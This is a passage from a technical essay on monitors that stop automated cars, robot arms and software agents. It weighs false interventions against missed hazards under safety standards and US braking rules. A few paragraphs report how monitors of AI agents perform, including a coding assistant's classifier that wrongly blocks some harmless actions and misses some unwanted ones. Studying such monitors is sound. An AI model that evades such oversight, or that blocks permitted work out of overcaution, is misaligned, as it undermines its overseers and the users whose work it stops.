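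Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three measures to monitors for a network that detects objects in photographs taken from cars. They trained several monitors, including their own, and compared them with one that raised alarms at random. Their own monitor uses readable rules about conditions such as weather and image contrast. In the more demanding test, only a missed car stopped directly ahead counted as a hazard.

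| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Readable rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

The neural network removed most of the hazard, but it falsely rejected the detector's output on 77% of images, too many for a car to be able to drive. The monitor with readable rules falsely rejected only 3%, but it caught none of the hazards. Salvi and colleagues argue that little hazard was left to remove because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That may be true, but the result doesn't support their broader conclusion that the monitor makes the system safer. When they counted every missed object as a hazard, the random monitor had the highest Safety Gain, so Safety Gain is hard to interpret without Availability Cost.

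These figures are also imprecise. Only about a dozen of the images contained this hazard. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The monitor with the highest Safety Gain also differs between the paper's discussion and its results table.

### When a correct alarm isn't worth acting on

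Even an accurate alarm has little value if the drawbacks of stopping outweigh the benefits. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attempt failed if the arm hadn't finished its task after 220 steps. Monitors were meant to predict these failures so that the arm could stop early, reset and try again.

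In simulation, the researchers could observe what happened both with and without an intervention from the same starting point, which nobody can do on the road. They recorded 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and its software every eight or ten steps. They then restored 10,083 of these states and ran each forward repeatedly, producing 128,340 branches. In some branches the arm simply continued, and in others it first ran a scripted recovery, in which it paused, let go of the object if necessary and pulled back.

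The value of stopping a robot arm to help it depended heavily on the kind of help. In one set of 66 failed attempts, 14 contained a saved state from which the arm had at least an even chance of succeeding if it continued. With a scripted recovery, that number rose to 33. But for a deliberately weakened model, the recovery lowered the number from 50 of 51 failed attempts to 43.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if every alarm stops and resets the arm:

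f* = [p/(1 − p)] × [d·c·(T − t)]/(Δ + C)

Costs are in units of one reset, and the symbols mean:

- f* is the break-even false-alarm rate, as a share of the attempts that would have succeeded.
- p is the share of attempts that fail.
- d is the share of failures that the monitor detects.
- c is the cost of one step.
- T is the step at which a failing attempt ends by itself, and t is the step at which the monitor stops it.
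- Δ is the cost of an unnecessary reset, minus the steps saved by cutting the attempt short.
- C is the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor.

The first fraction adjusts for how common failures are. The second divides what the monitor saves on an average failure by what a false alarm wastes.

One monitor raised the alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. For one of the two models, it detected 88% of failures and stopped them at step 133 on average, which saved 87 steps. The researchers assumed that a typical successful attempt uses a tenth of the resources of a reset, so 87 steps are worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted 1.24 resets, about the amount that 14 correct alarms saved. Since 13.7% of attempts failed, the formula gives a maximum worthwhile false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, and using it raised the average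 resources needed to complete a task by more than a quarter.

Detecting failures perfectly would make little difference. Even if a monitor recognised every failure at the first step, it could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts before the losses outweighed the savings. The range covers both models and different assumptions about when the false alarms occur.

The monitors looked much better on ordinary measures of accuracy. The researchers tested five kinds of monitor on several sets of attempts, for a total of 15 combinations, and judged each combination by five common measures of detection and timing. Of the 75 verdicts, 61 were favourable, though the verdicts overlap and so aren't independent. But in none of the 15 combinations did acting on the alarms lead to smaller losses than never intervening.

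This is partly because every failed attempt lasted the full 220 steps. Three of the five measures were versions of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. A score that only measured an attempt's length had an AUROC of 1, although it could not help anyone stop a failure early.

The researchers also used the cost calculation to choose the thresholds. In five of eight cases, the monitor never raised an alarm in the final test at the chosen threshold. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't make any monitor clearly worthwhile for the two stronger models. Intervening did lower the total cost in three of six tests with weakened models. The largest reduction, 0.04 resets per task, was in a test where 34% of attempts failed.

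These results are strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't make an alarm useful, but weak evidence about how many false interventions are acceptable in a car. The study took place entirely in simulation, its failures only wasted time, and the researchers chose the penalties themselves.

Suppose the formula also included damage worth one reset for each failure, and the monitor's alarm always came early enough to prevent that damage. The limit on the same monitor's false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, so its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. If each failure caused an injury instead, the limit would be far higher.

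In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that either undid a software agent's last action or warned the agent that it was likely to fail. They found that intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d), where d is the share of successful runs that the interventions ruin and r is the share of failing runs that they rescue. Although the monitor had an AUROC of 0.94, its interventions cut one model's success rate on a set of questions from 64% to at most 38.5%. In simulated household tasks, where d was about 56% and r about 12%, the failure rate had to exceed 82% for interventions to help. It was about 89%, and they helped slightly.

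Interventions can also be worthwhile when restarting uses few resources. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system by Wang and colleagues that restarts unpromising runs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the system reduced the amount of text the language model had to process by 14.6 to 20.4%.

False blocks by monitors that stop individual actions of software agents follow the same pattern. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that check whether a database has changed since the agent last read it. A guard that reacted to any change blocked all of the harmless changes in the benchmark, and one that reacted only to changes in the relevant record blocked 80%. A third, which checked whether the specific conditions for a safe action still held, blocked none. All three stopped every dangerous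 action that the conditions covered, but the third guard let through all five hazards missing from its conditions, while the two cruder guards stopped three of them. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code uses a classifier to block risky actions. According to figures relayed by gu-log (2026), the classifier's first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. In a separate set of 52 actions that exceeded what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much harm the missed actions would do, which the error rates don't measure.

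## What do safety standards and vehicle rules demand?

Safety standards and vehicle rules usually limit missed hazards more tightly than false interventions. None of the documents in this table sets a general maximum for how often a monitor may intervene falsely. Some require the company to choose and justify its own limit, and others specify tests for a few situations in which monitors have gone wrong before.

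| | Missed hazards | False interventions |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (electronic safety systems in general) | Maximum rate for each integrity level | No maximum |
| IEC 61511 (process plants) | Maximum rate for each integrity level | The company sets a maximum |
| ISO 26262 (faults in road vehicles) | Integrity level based on the danger | Integrity level based on the danger |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles without a fault) | The company justifies a limit | The company justifies a limit |
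| UN Regulation 152 (emergency braking) | Track tests | A few set scenarios |
| FMVSS 127 (emergency braking, US) | Track tests | Two track tests |
| UL 4600 (driverless vehicles) | The company argues its case | The company argues its case |

The IEC, ISO and UL standards are voluntary, although customers and regulators often expect companies to follow them. The UN regulation and FMVSS 127 are law in the countries that apply them.

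### Trip limits in process plants

Suppose a safety system closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Under IEC 61508, engineers give this function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4. If the plant rarely needs the function, SIL 1 means it fails less than one time in 10 when needed, and SIL 4 means less than one time in 10,000.

These grades cover only dangerous failures. IEC 61508 classifies a spurious activation as a safe failure because it assumes the plant is left in a safe state, but Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that this isn't always true. An airbag that goes off while someone is driving is a hazard, and so is a valve that closes without warning at the outlet of an oil-gas separator. Even a harmless shutdown strains the equipment and requires a restart, during which accidents are more likely. Frequent false alarms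 also make operators trust the system less.

IEC 61511, which IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) describes as the process-sector version of IEC 61508, goes further by requiring the specification for each safety function to include a maximum allowable spurious trip rate. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers must also estimate the rate and consider it when they choose a design, but that the standard doesn't tell them how.

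Together, the two requirements set the trade-off between spurious trips and missed hazards. Suppose the pressure gets too high once every ten years and the system fails to respond one time in 200, so that it misses a hazard once every 2,000 years. If the company allows one spurious trip every ten years, it accepts 200 spurious trips for each missed hazard. That may be sensible if a trip halts production for a day and a missed hazard could destroy the plant, but the company has to make that judgement itself.

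Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the spurious trip rate by adding three contributions:

- A component of the safety system fails and triggers it.
- The system responds to something harmless, such as sunlight that a detector takes for a fire.
- The system finds a dangerous fault in itself and shuts the plant down as a precaution.

In a car, sensing errors and wrong predictions belong to the second group. Engineers can estimate the first and third groups from records of how often components fail, but they can't use those records to estimate how often a camera will mistake a shadow for an obstacle.

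A spurious trip is also a narrower event than a false intervention. Lundteigen and Rausand define it as one that happens without a "specified process demand", the condition the system is supposed to respond to. If engineers set a tank's pressure limit far too low, a trip at that limit isn't spurious, even if the tank was never in danger. A plant could therefore stay within its maximum spurious trip rate and still shut down needlessly every month because of an overly cautious rule.

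### A safety score that false trips can improve

IEC 61508 doesn't merely leave false trips unlimited. One of its measures can reward them. The safe failure fraction is the share of a device's failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) / all failures

Under the standard, how much redundancy a device needs depends on this fraction. For a complex device, such as one with a microprocessor, a single unit can serve in functions up to SIL 1 if the fraction is between 60% and 90%, and up to SIL 2 if it is between 90% and 99%.

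Suppose a pressure sensor has 800 failures per billion hours. Of these, 500 are spurious trips, 200 are dangerous failures that it detects and 100 are dangerous failures that it doesn't detect. Its safe failure fraction is 700/800, or 87.5%, so the limit is SIL 1. If a design change adds 300 spurious trips and leaves everything else the same, the fraction becomes 1,000/1,100, or 91%, and the limit rises to SIL 2, even though the sensor has the same rate of dangerous failures and 60% more spurious trips.

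An engineer could also reach 90% by improving the sensor's self-checks to catch 20 of the 100 undetected failures. That would make the plant safer, but the improved sensor scores slightly lower under the formula than the one with extra false trips.

To earn the higher grade, the engineer has to show that the whole function fails rarely enough when needed. Extra false trips don't help with that calculation, but they can remove the need for a second sensor, which is there in case the calculation is wrong.

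The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 emphasised that "safe" failures are only those that force a safe state, such as a spurious trip, according to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*. This stopped manufacturers from improving the safe failure fraction by counting failures that have no effect, such as a broken indicator light. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes an earlier reliability method that already left out such failures, and notes that a committee draft of the new edition did the same. But this change doesn't answer the criticism about false trips, because the formula still counts them as safe failures.

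The other change, an alternative called Route 2H, does address it by letting engineers ignore the safe failure fraction if the system has a minimum amount of redundancy and they have adequate data on failures in actual use. Engineers who choose this route gain nothing from a device that trips more often. The original route remains available, so the incentive is weaker but still exists.

### When braking is the hazard

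In road vehicles, engineers can't assume that an intervention leads to a safe state. Under ISO 26262, unintended braking can be a hazardous event with its own integrity level (ASIL), which depends on three scores:

- Severity runs from S0 to S3, where S3 covers life-threatening and fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. E3 covers situations that make up 1 to 10% of driving time, and E4 covers more common ones.
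- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. C3 means that fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid the harm.

If none of the scores is zero, their sum determines the level. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a car falsely brakes to a standstill from 30 m/s on a motorway with another car one second behind. A crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. If someone is following that closely for 5% of the driving time, exposure is E3. The driver behind has a gap of 30 metres but needs 45 with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. If close following took up 12% of the driving time, the level would be ASIL D.

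The result is different if the monitor can only slow the car by 5 mph. Nearly every driver behind could cope, and a collision would probably be minor, so the scores might be S1, E3 and C1. These add up to 5, so the event needs no ASIL. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to limit how hard or how long a monitor can brake, but a monitor with that limit can't stop the car for a real obstacle.

In an ordinary car, preventing false interventions may require a higher integrity level than preventing missed ones. If automatic emergency braking fails to act, the driver can still brake, as in a car without the system, but if it brakes needlessly, the driver behind has no warning. A driverless car has nobody to brake when the monitor doesn't, so a missed hazard on an ordinary road could score S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. Its monitor therefore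 needs high integrity against both missed hazards and false interventions.

In many machines, designers can make a monitor safe by having it stop the machine whenever the monitor's own computer fails. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) notes that such fail-safe designs can make a system prone to spurious activation. If an unnecessary stop on a motorway is an ASIL C event, a computer crash that triggers one is also a dangerous failure, so designers can't rely on this approach in a car. They need a second computer that can keep the car moving, or a gentler fallback.

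### The doer still matters

The hazard of unintended braking also makes it harder to justify giving the learned planner, the doer, a low integrity level or none. Suppose the monitor brakes hard whenever it catches a dangerous proposal from the planner, but misses one in 1,000. If the planner makes one such proposal every 1,000 hours, the car brakes hard about once every 1,000 hours and follows a dangerous path once in a million hours. If the planner makes one every hour, the car brakes hard about once an hour and follows a dangerous path once every 1,000 hours.

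The hard braking is correct by the definitions used so far, because the planner's proposals were dangerous, but the driver behind still sees a car stopping on a clear road. Under ISO 26262, a component whose failure can cause a hazardous event normally takes on the integrity level of that event. A planner whose mistakes regularly trigger full braking is such a component, even if the monitor works perfectly. Its developers have to either show that these mistakes are rare or make the fallback gentle enough not to be hazardous.

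ISO 26262 also addresses availability, though as guidance rather than a requirement. A chapter in Part 10 of the 2018 edition covers functions whose loss is itself dangerous, such as steering in a driverless car. Switching these off isn't a safe response to a fault, so designers use redundancy to keep them working, perhaps in a reduced form, until the vehicle reaches a safe state. The chapter concerns availability only where losing the function could hurt someone, so it doesn't cover a robotaxi that often fails to leave the depot.

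### An acceptable rate of false braking

ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by faults, while ISO 21448 covers those caused by the limits of a design that is working as intended. For example, ISO 21448 applies when a radar correctly measures the echo from a steel bridge and the car brakes for it.

Its guidance includes a way to derive an acceptable rate of false emergency braking from accident statistics. Engineers first decide how much harm the braking may cause, then work backwards through the steps that lead from one false intervention to that harm:

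acceptable rate of false braking = A / (P_exposure × P_uncontrolled × P_severity)

The symbols mean:

- A is the rate of harm that the engineers are willing to accept.
- P_exposure is the probability that someone is close enough behind to be at risk.
- P_uncontrolled is the probability that this person can't avoid a crash.
- P_severity is the probability that the crash causes the kind of harm in question.

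In the IIHS study of Waymo crashes, other vehicles rear-ended human-driven cars 0.43 times per million miles. Suppose engineers allow false braking to raise this rate by 1%, or one extra crash per 230 million miles. If they count every crash, P_severity is 1. If they also guess that someone is close behind one time in ten, and that one in ten of those drivers can't avoid a crash, the car can brake falsely at most once every 2.3 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 7 million miles of driving without a false intervention.

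The limit depends heavily on the guesses. If both probabilities were 0.3, it would be one false intervention per 21 million miles. If the engineers used Cruise's rate of ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, it would be one per 300,000 miles. The engineers also have to choose the 1% themselves, because accident statistics can't determine it.

The hypothetical monitor that intervened falsely every 10,000 miles would exceed even the most lenient of these limits by a factor of 30. Yet in the previous section's calculation, it reduced injuries by 96%. The results differ because that calculation subtracts the harm a monitor causes from the harm it prevents, while these limits cap the harm it causes regardless of its benefits.

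There is a good argument for judging a system by its total harm, from missed hazards and false braking together, because this saves the most people. There is also a good argument for a separate limit on harm from false braking, because it protects the motorcyclist behind, who bears most of the risk from false braking and gets little of the benefit. ISO 21448 doesn't settle which approach to use. It lets companies justify their limits with different principles, including a positive risk balance, under which the benefits can offset the added harm.

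### Track tests for false braking

Regulators mostly test emergency braking on finished cars. UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, includes scenarios in which a car should not brake, such as turning, driving between two parked cars, and approaching a parked car on a curve.

The US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, has two such tests. In its explanation of the 2024 rule, NHTSA describes them:

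- The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 mm thick, and some sensors have mistaken such plates for obstacles.
- The car drives between two stopped vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, which are 4.5 metres apart.

The car passes if the system adds no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver. Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero, because passengers notice 0.25 g and it could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA kept the limit because weaker automatic braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre friction and is unlikely to cause a crash. The limit still allows braking that drivers dislike. A car that lost 10 mph over three seconds, as in the milder Tesla complaints, would average only 0.15 g.

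The tests for missed hazards are much more demanding. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA refused to let manufacturers pass a test by succeeding in only some of the runs, such as five out of seven. The UN regulation, by contrast, allows some low-speed contact.

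Carmakers argued that the no-contact rule would cause more false braking because the system has to decide earlier. Stopping distances support this concern. Ignoring delays, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h, the top speed in NHTSA's earlier ratings test with a stopped vehicle. It needs 31 metres from 80 km/h, the top speed in the new version. At 31 metres, the sensors have less information about what is ahead, and the driver has more time to steer around it. Honda's example was a car parked on the right where the road curves left, because the parked car can appear to be straight ahead.

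NHTSA replied that a well-designed system can detect the curve and that manufacturers should improve the weak ones. Carmakers expected the rule to move their systems along the same error curve described in the previous section, while NHTSA expected better technology to give them a better curve. Its evidence was a test of six cars from the 2023 model year. One car avoided contact at least once in every test with a vehicle ahead, but in the hardest test it did so in only two of five runs. This shows that the braking is physically possible, but not how often the same car would brake falsely in traffic.

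### What a few passes can show

The false-braking tests can catch a system that always makes the same mistake, but they are almost useless for measuring rare errors. If a radar treats every steel plate as a stopped car, one run will reveal it. But a car that braked falsely on half of all steel plates would still have a one-in-16 chance of passing four runs in a row. Ten clean runs show with 95% confidence only that the false-braking rate is below 26%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and the result would still apply only to steel plates in similar conditions.

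One industry group objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific false-braking test. NHTSA conceded that its two tests are "by no means comprehensive" but thought they would stop old problems from returning. It also believes excessive false braking may be a safety defect, so it can still investigate cars that pass the tests.

NHTSA considered having manufacturers keep documents showing that they followed standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to reduce false braking. These documents might have revealed more about rare errors. NHTSA thought them useful but preferred to test the finished car, and it can still request them in an investigation.

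The other idea was to make cars record every significant automatic braking event, for example any that reduced the speed by more than 20 km/h. This could have covered millions of cars in real traffic. Volkswagen replied that in most cases nobody could tell whether the braking was justified without camera images, which most current cars couldn't store. NHTSA left the idea for a possible future rule. A count of these events would still have been useful for comparing similar models, even without knowing which were false.

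### The American rule in 2026

Carmakers don't have to comply with FMVSS 127 yet. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and made small changes that November. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and Harris and colleagues report that the court paused the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule. According to J. J. Keller, a compliance company, the amended rule took effect on 20 March 2025. The deadline for large manufacturers remained 1 September 2029.

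On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes a proposed rule, despite its headline, so the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add procedures to check that the system detects its own malfunctions.

CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA cited tests of 2025 models that struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. In Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the president of the carmakers' association predicts that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically unless NHTSA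 changes it substantially. The association's members have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but the mechanism he describes is real. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, so false braking would have to become much more harmful than it appears to be now to outweigh those benefits.

### Rules for automated driving

Track tests are even less informative for a car that drives itself, because its monitor must handle everything on the road. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, instead limits the effects of a false intervention. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car. It should then normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

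These limits apply to every hand-over, so they reduce the harm from unnecessary ones without anyone having to identify them. The ten seconds would be enough for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but not for the slowest. The limit on braking gives the driver behind more time than an emergency stop would, though the car may still stop in a motorway lane. The regulation allows harder braking when a collision is imminent, so a monitor that wrongly detects an obstacle can still trigger full braking.

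UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, sets no pass mark for false interventions or missed hazards. The developer writes a safety case and an independent assessor reviews it. A thorough safety case would treat needless braking in front of a motorcyclist as a hazard and give evidence of how often it happens. The UN's more recent work on a regulation for automated driving also relies on a safety case, along with audits and monitoring of cars in use. This approach can account for rare events that no track test would reveal, but the developer proposes the acceptable rate of false interventions and the assessor decides whether the evidence supports it.

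## Can a monitor interfere less without protecting less?

Standards mostly leave companies to decide how many false interventions to accept for each missed hazard. Better information can make this decision easier by letting engineers reduce false interventions without missing more hazards. Engineers can also make each false intervention less harmful. But some popular remedies only make the monitor act later or less often. All of these remedies require equipment, add delay or rely on assumptions that engineers then have to justify in the safety case.

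### Letting channels vote

Process plants often use several channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and let them vote on whether to trip. A two-out-of-three system trips when at least two of its three channels vote to trip.

The number of channels and votes determines how often the system fails when needed and how often it trips falsely. The formulas use four symbols:

- λ_D is the rate at which a channel fails dangerously without anyone noticing.
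- T is the time between the tests that reveal such failures.
- λ_S is the rate at which a channel falsely calls for a trip.
- r is the time it takes to repair a channel after a false call.

The probability that a channel has failed dangerously by time t after a test is about λ_D·t. For a single channel, this averages λ_D·T/2 from 0 to T. A one-out-of-two system fails only if both channels have failed, so its failure probability is (λ_D·t)², which averages (λ_D·T)²/3. A two-out-of-two system fails if either channel has failed, so its probability is double that of a single channel. A two-out-of-three system fails if any of its three pairs of channels has failed, so its average is three times the one-out-of-two average.

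A one-out-of-two system trips falsely whenever either channel makes a false call, which happens at a rate of 2·λ_S. A two-out-of-two system trips falsely only if the other channel also makes a false call before staff repair the first, which has a probability of λ_S·r. With three channels, any of the three can make the first false call and either of the other two can make the second.

| System | Probability of failing when needed | Rate of false trips |
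|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | λ_D·T/2 | λ_S |
| One-out-of-two | (λ_D·T)²/3 | 2·λ_S |
| Two-out-of-two | λ_D·T | 2·λ_S²·r |
| Two-out-of-three | (λ_D·T)² | 6·λ_S²·r |

Suppose each channel has one dangerous failure and five false calls per million hours. Staff test the channels once a year and take eight hours to repair a channel after a false call. The next table compares the results if the channels fail independently with the results if 10% of each channel's failures affect all the channels at once.

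| System | Fails when needed (independent) | One false trip every (independent) | Fails when needed (10% shared) | One false trip every (10% shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 1 in 228 | 23 years | 1 in 228 | 23 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 39,000 | 11 years | 1 in 2,200 | 12 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 1 in 114 | 285,000 years | 1 in 120 | 230 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 13,000 | 95,000 years | 1 in 2,000 | 230 years |

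With two channels, engineers have to choose which error to reduce. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that a one-out-of-two system causes more false trips but is more likely to shut the process down when needed. A two-out-of-two system causes fewer false trips but misses about twice as many hazards as a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors compared with a single channel, but the plant has to buy and maintain three channels.

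Shared failures remove most of the benefit. If 10% of failures are shared, the two-out-of-two system trips falsely about 1,250 times as often as the formula for independent failures predicts. Almost all of its false trips then come from these shared failures, so more channels or faster repairs would hardly help. *Spurious activations of safety-instrumented systems* (2015), a master's thesis, also identifies common causes as the largest contributor to spurious trips. The 10% is an assumption. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates such fractions from operating experience.

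The rate of false trips also depends on the repair time. The formulas in PTQ (2024), a refining magazine, use the interval between tests instead of the repair time. If a false call can go unnoticed until the yearly test, two independent channels trip falsely about once every 560 years rather than once every 285,000.

### Voting among a car's sensors

BMW uses voting in its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version in which radar, camera and lidar each have their own channel. Each channel tracks objects and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. The car makes an emergency stop only if at least two channels request it, so one faulty sensor cannot cause a false stop or prevent a necessary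 one.

Voting also makes testing easier. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. To allow for the small sample, the researchers estimate each sensor's miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

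This saving disappears if the sensors share even a rare weakness. Suppose heavy spray blinds the camera and the lidar together in one encounter out of 10,000. The system then misses about ten times as many pedestrians as the calculation predicts. The tests would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters includes such a case.

The stricter the target, the harder it is to rule out shared errors. For a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, Werling and colleagues derive a limit of one miss in two million encounters. Three equally good, independent channels that vote could meet this limit if each missed one vehicle in 2,450. But two channels must not share an error in more than one encounter in two million, and showing that directly would take about as much testing as the voting was supposed to save. They therefore include a step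 for modelling dependencies. For example, rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

Learned perception channels are especially likely to share errors. Developers may train them on the same recordings, so if those contain no overturned lorries, every channel may fail to recognise one. Even separately trained networks tend to make errors on the same scenes, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van.

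Suppose 1% of scenes are hard. Two networks each miss half the pedestrians in hard scenes and one in 1,000 in easy ones, and their errors are independent within each kind of scene. Each network misses 0.6% of pedestrians overall. An engineer who assumed the errors were independent across all scenes would expect both networks to miss about one pedestrian in 28,000, but they would both miss one in 400.

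False detections work the same way. If one camera network classifies a shadow as a solid object, another may do the same, and two votes for braking are then no better than one. A radar is unlikely to detect the shadow as an object, so voting among different kinds of sensor is more promising than voting among networks that use the same camera.

Duplication remains expensive even with better sensors. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) warns that even an apparently cheap duplicate can be a substantial burden to integrate and maintain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking as usually neither affordable nor desirable. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each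 one could meet the safety requirement alone. Any of BMW's sensors can miss an object, so all three channels have to keep the original level, and the standard doesn't make them cheaper.

### Waiting for confirmation

A single channel can take a kind of vote over time by acting only after it has detected an object in several consecutive frames. If it requires five frames and receives ten per second, the fifth arrives 0.4 seconds after the first. At 30 m/s, the car travels 12 metres in that time. If it could have stopped just short of the obstacle by braking at 8 m/s² without the delay, it now hits the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s (50 km/h). At the same speed, a car travels 30 metres during a one-second delay like the one Uber programmed into its test cars.

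The actual delay is often longer because a sensor can miss a real object for a frame, which restarts the count. If the sensor detects the object in 90% of frames, independently each time, it takes an average of seven frames to get five detections in a row. At 70%, it takes an average of more than 16, and the car travels over 45 metres between the first frame and the last. The rule therefore causes the longest delays in fog and darkness, when sensors miss objects more often and an early warning is most important.

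Waiting to confirm a detection does no harm if the car still has time to stop. Suppose an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. The car needs 56 metres to stop at 8 m/s², so the monitor can keep checking the detection for nearly 1.5 seconds before it has to brake. If the obstacle appears at 58 metres, the monitor has to act almost immediately. A monitor that adjusts its wait to the time left can therefore dismiss many brief false detections without delaying any emergency stop past the last safe moment.

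*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a design for automated cars. The monitor calculates the last moment at which an emergency manoeuvre would still work and often waits before it intervenes, so that a false alarm can clear. But safety then depends on that calculation, and a monitor that overestimates the distance to an obstacle will wait too long.

### Braking gently first

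When a detection is uncertain, a monitor can brake gently while it waits for more evidence. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a possible obstacle and brakes at 2 m/s² for one second. If the obstacle isn't real, the car has lost 2 m/s. A driver behind who reacts 1.5 seconds later loses about 3 metres of the gap, compared with 45 metres if the car had stopped completely.

If the obstacle is real, the car then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 78 metres after first detecting it. Full braking from the start would take 56 metres, and waiting one second without braking would take 86. Gentle braking during that second therefore saves 8 of the 30 metres that waiting adds.

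A monitor that wants to avoid hard braking altogether has to start earlier. Hanselaar and colleagues calculate the extra notice as

extra notice = (v/2) × (1/a − 1/b)

where v is the car's speed, a is the gentle deceleration and b is the hardest. At 20 m/s, braking at 3.5 m/s² instead of 8 takes 1.6 seconds more notice. The monitor has to decide 32 metres further from the obstacle, where it knows less about what is ahead. It will probably intervene falsely more often, but each false intervention will be milder.

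BMW's design separates gentle braking from hard braking. Normally a "comfort channel" combines data from all the sensors and slows the car smoothly. The voting system brakes hard only if the comfort channel doesn't respond enough. Werling and colleagues usually state the false-braking requirement as a ban on unnecessary braking "above comfort level", so gentle false braking doesn't violate it. Similarly, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that a milder response made a robot arm's false alarms less disruptive.

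The monitor can also adjust its response to the traffic behind the car. If one missed hazard does as much harm as 380 false interventions, as estimated earlier, hard braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real hazard is above one in 380. But suppose a motorcyclist is following so closely that one in 50 hard stops would injure her, and that one in five missed hazards injures someone. Hard braking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real hazard is above one in ten. Below that, gentle braking or a lane change may be better.

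This requires reliable information about the motorcyclist. In the Cruise recall, the sensors could lose precision when someone was very close behind. Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, tested software to detect when another vehicle is tailgating an automated car. The software identified tailgating in a simulator, but false positives and false negatives remained a problem. A monitor that wrongly detects someone close behind might brake too gently for a pedestrian.

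### Making the envelope less pessimistic

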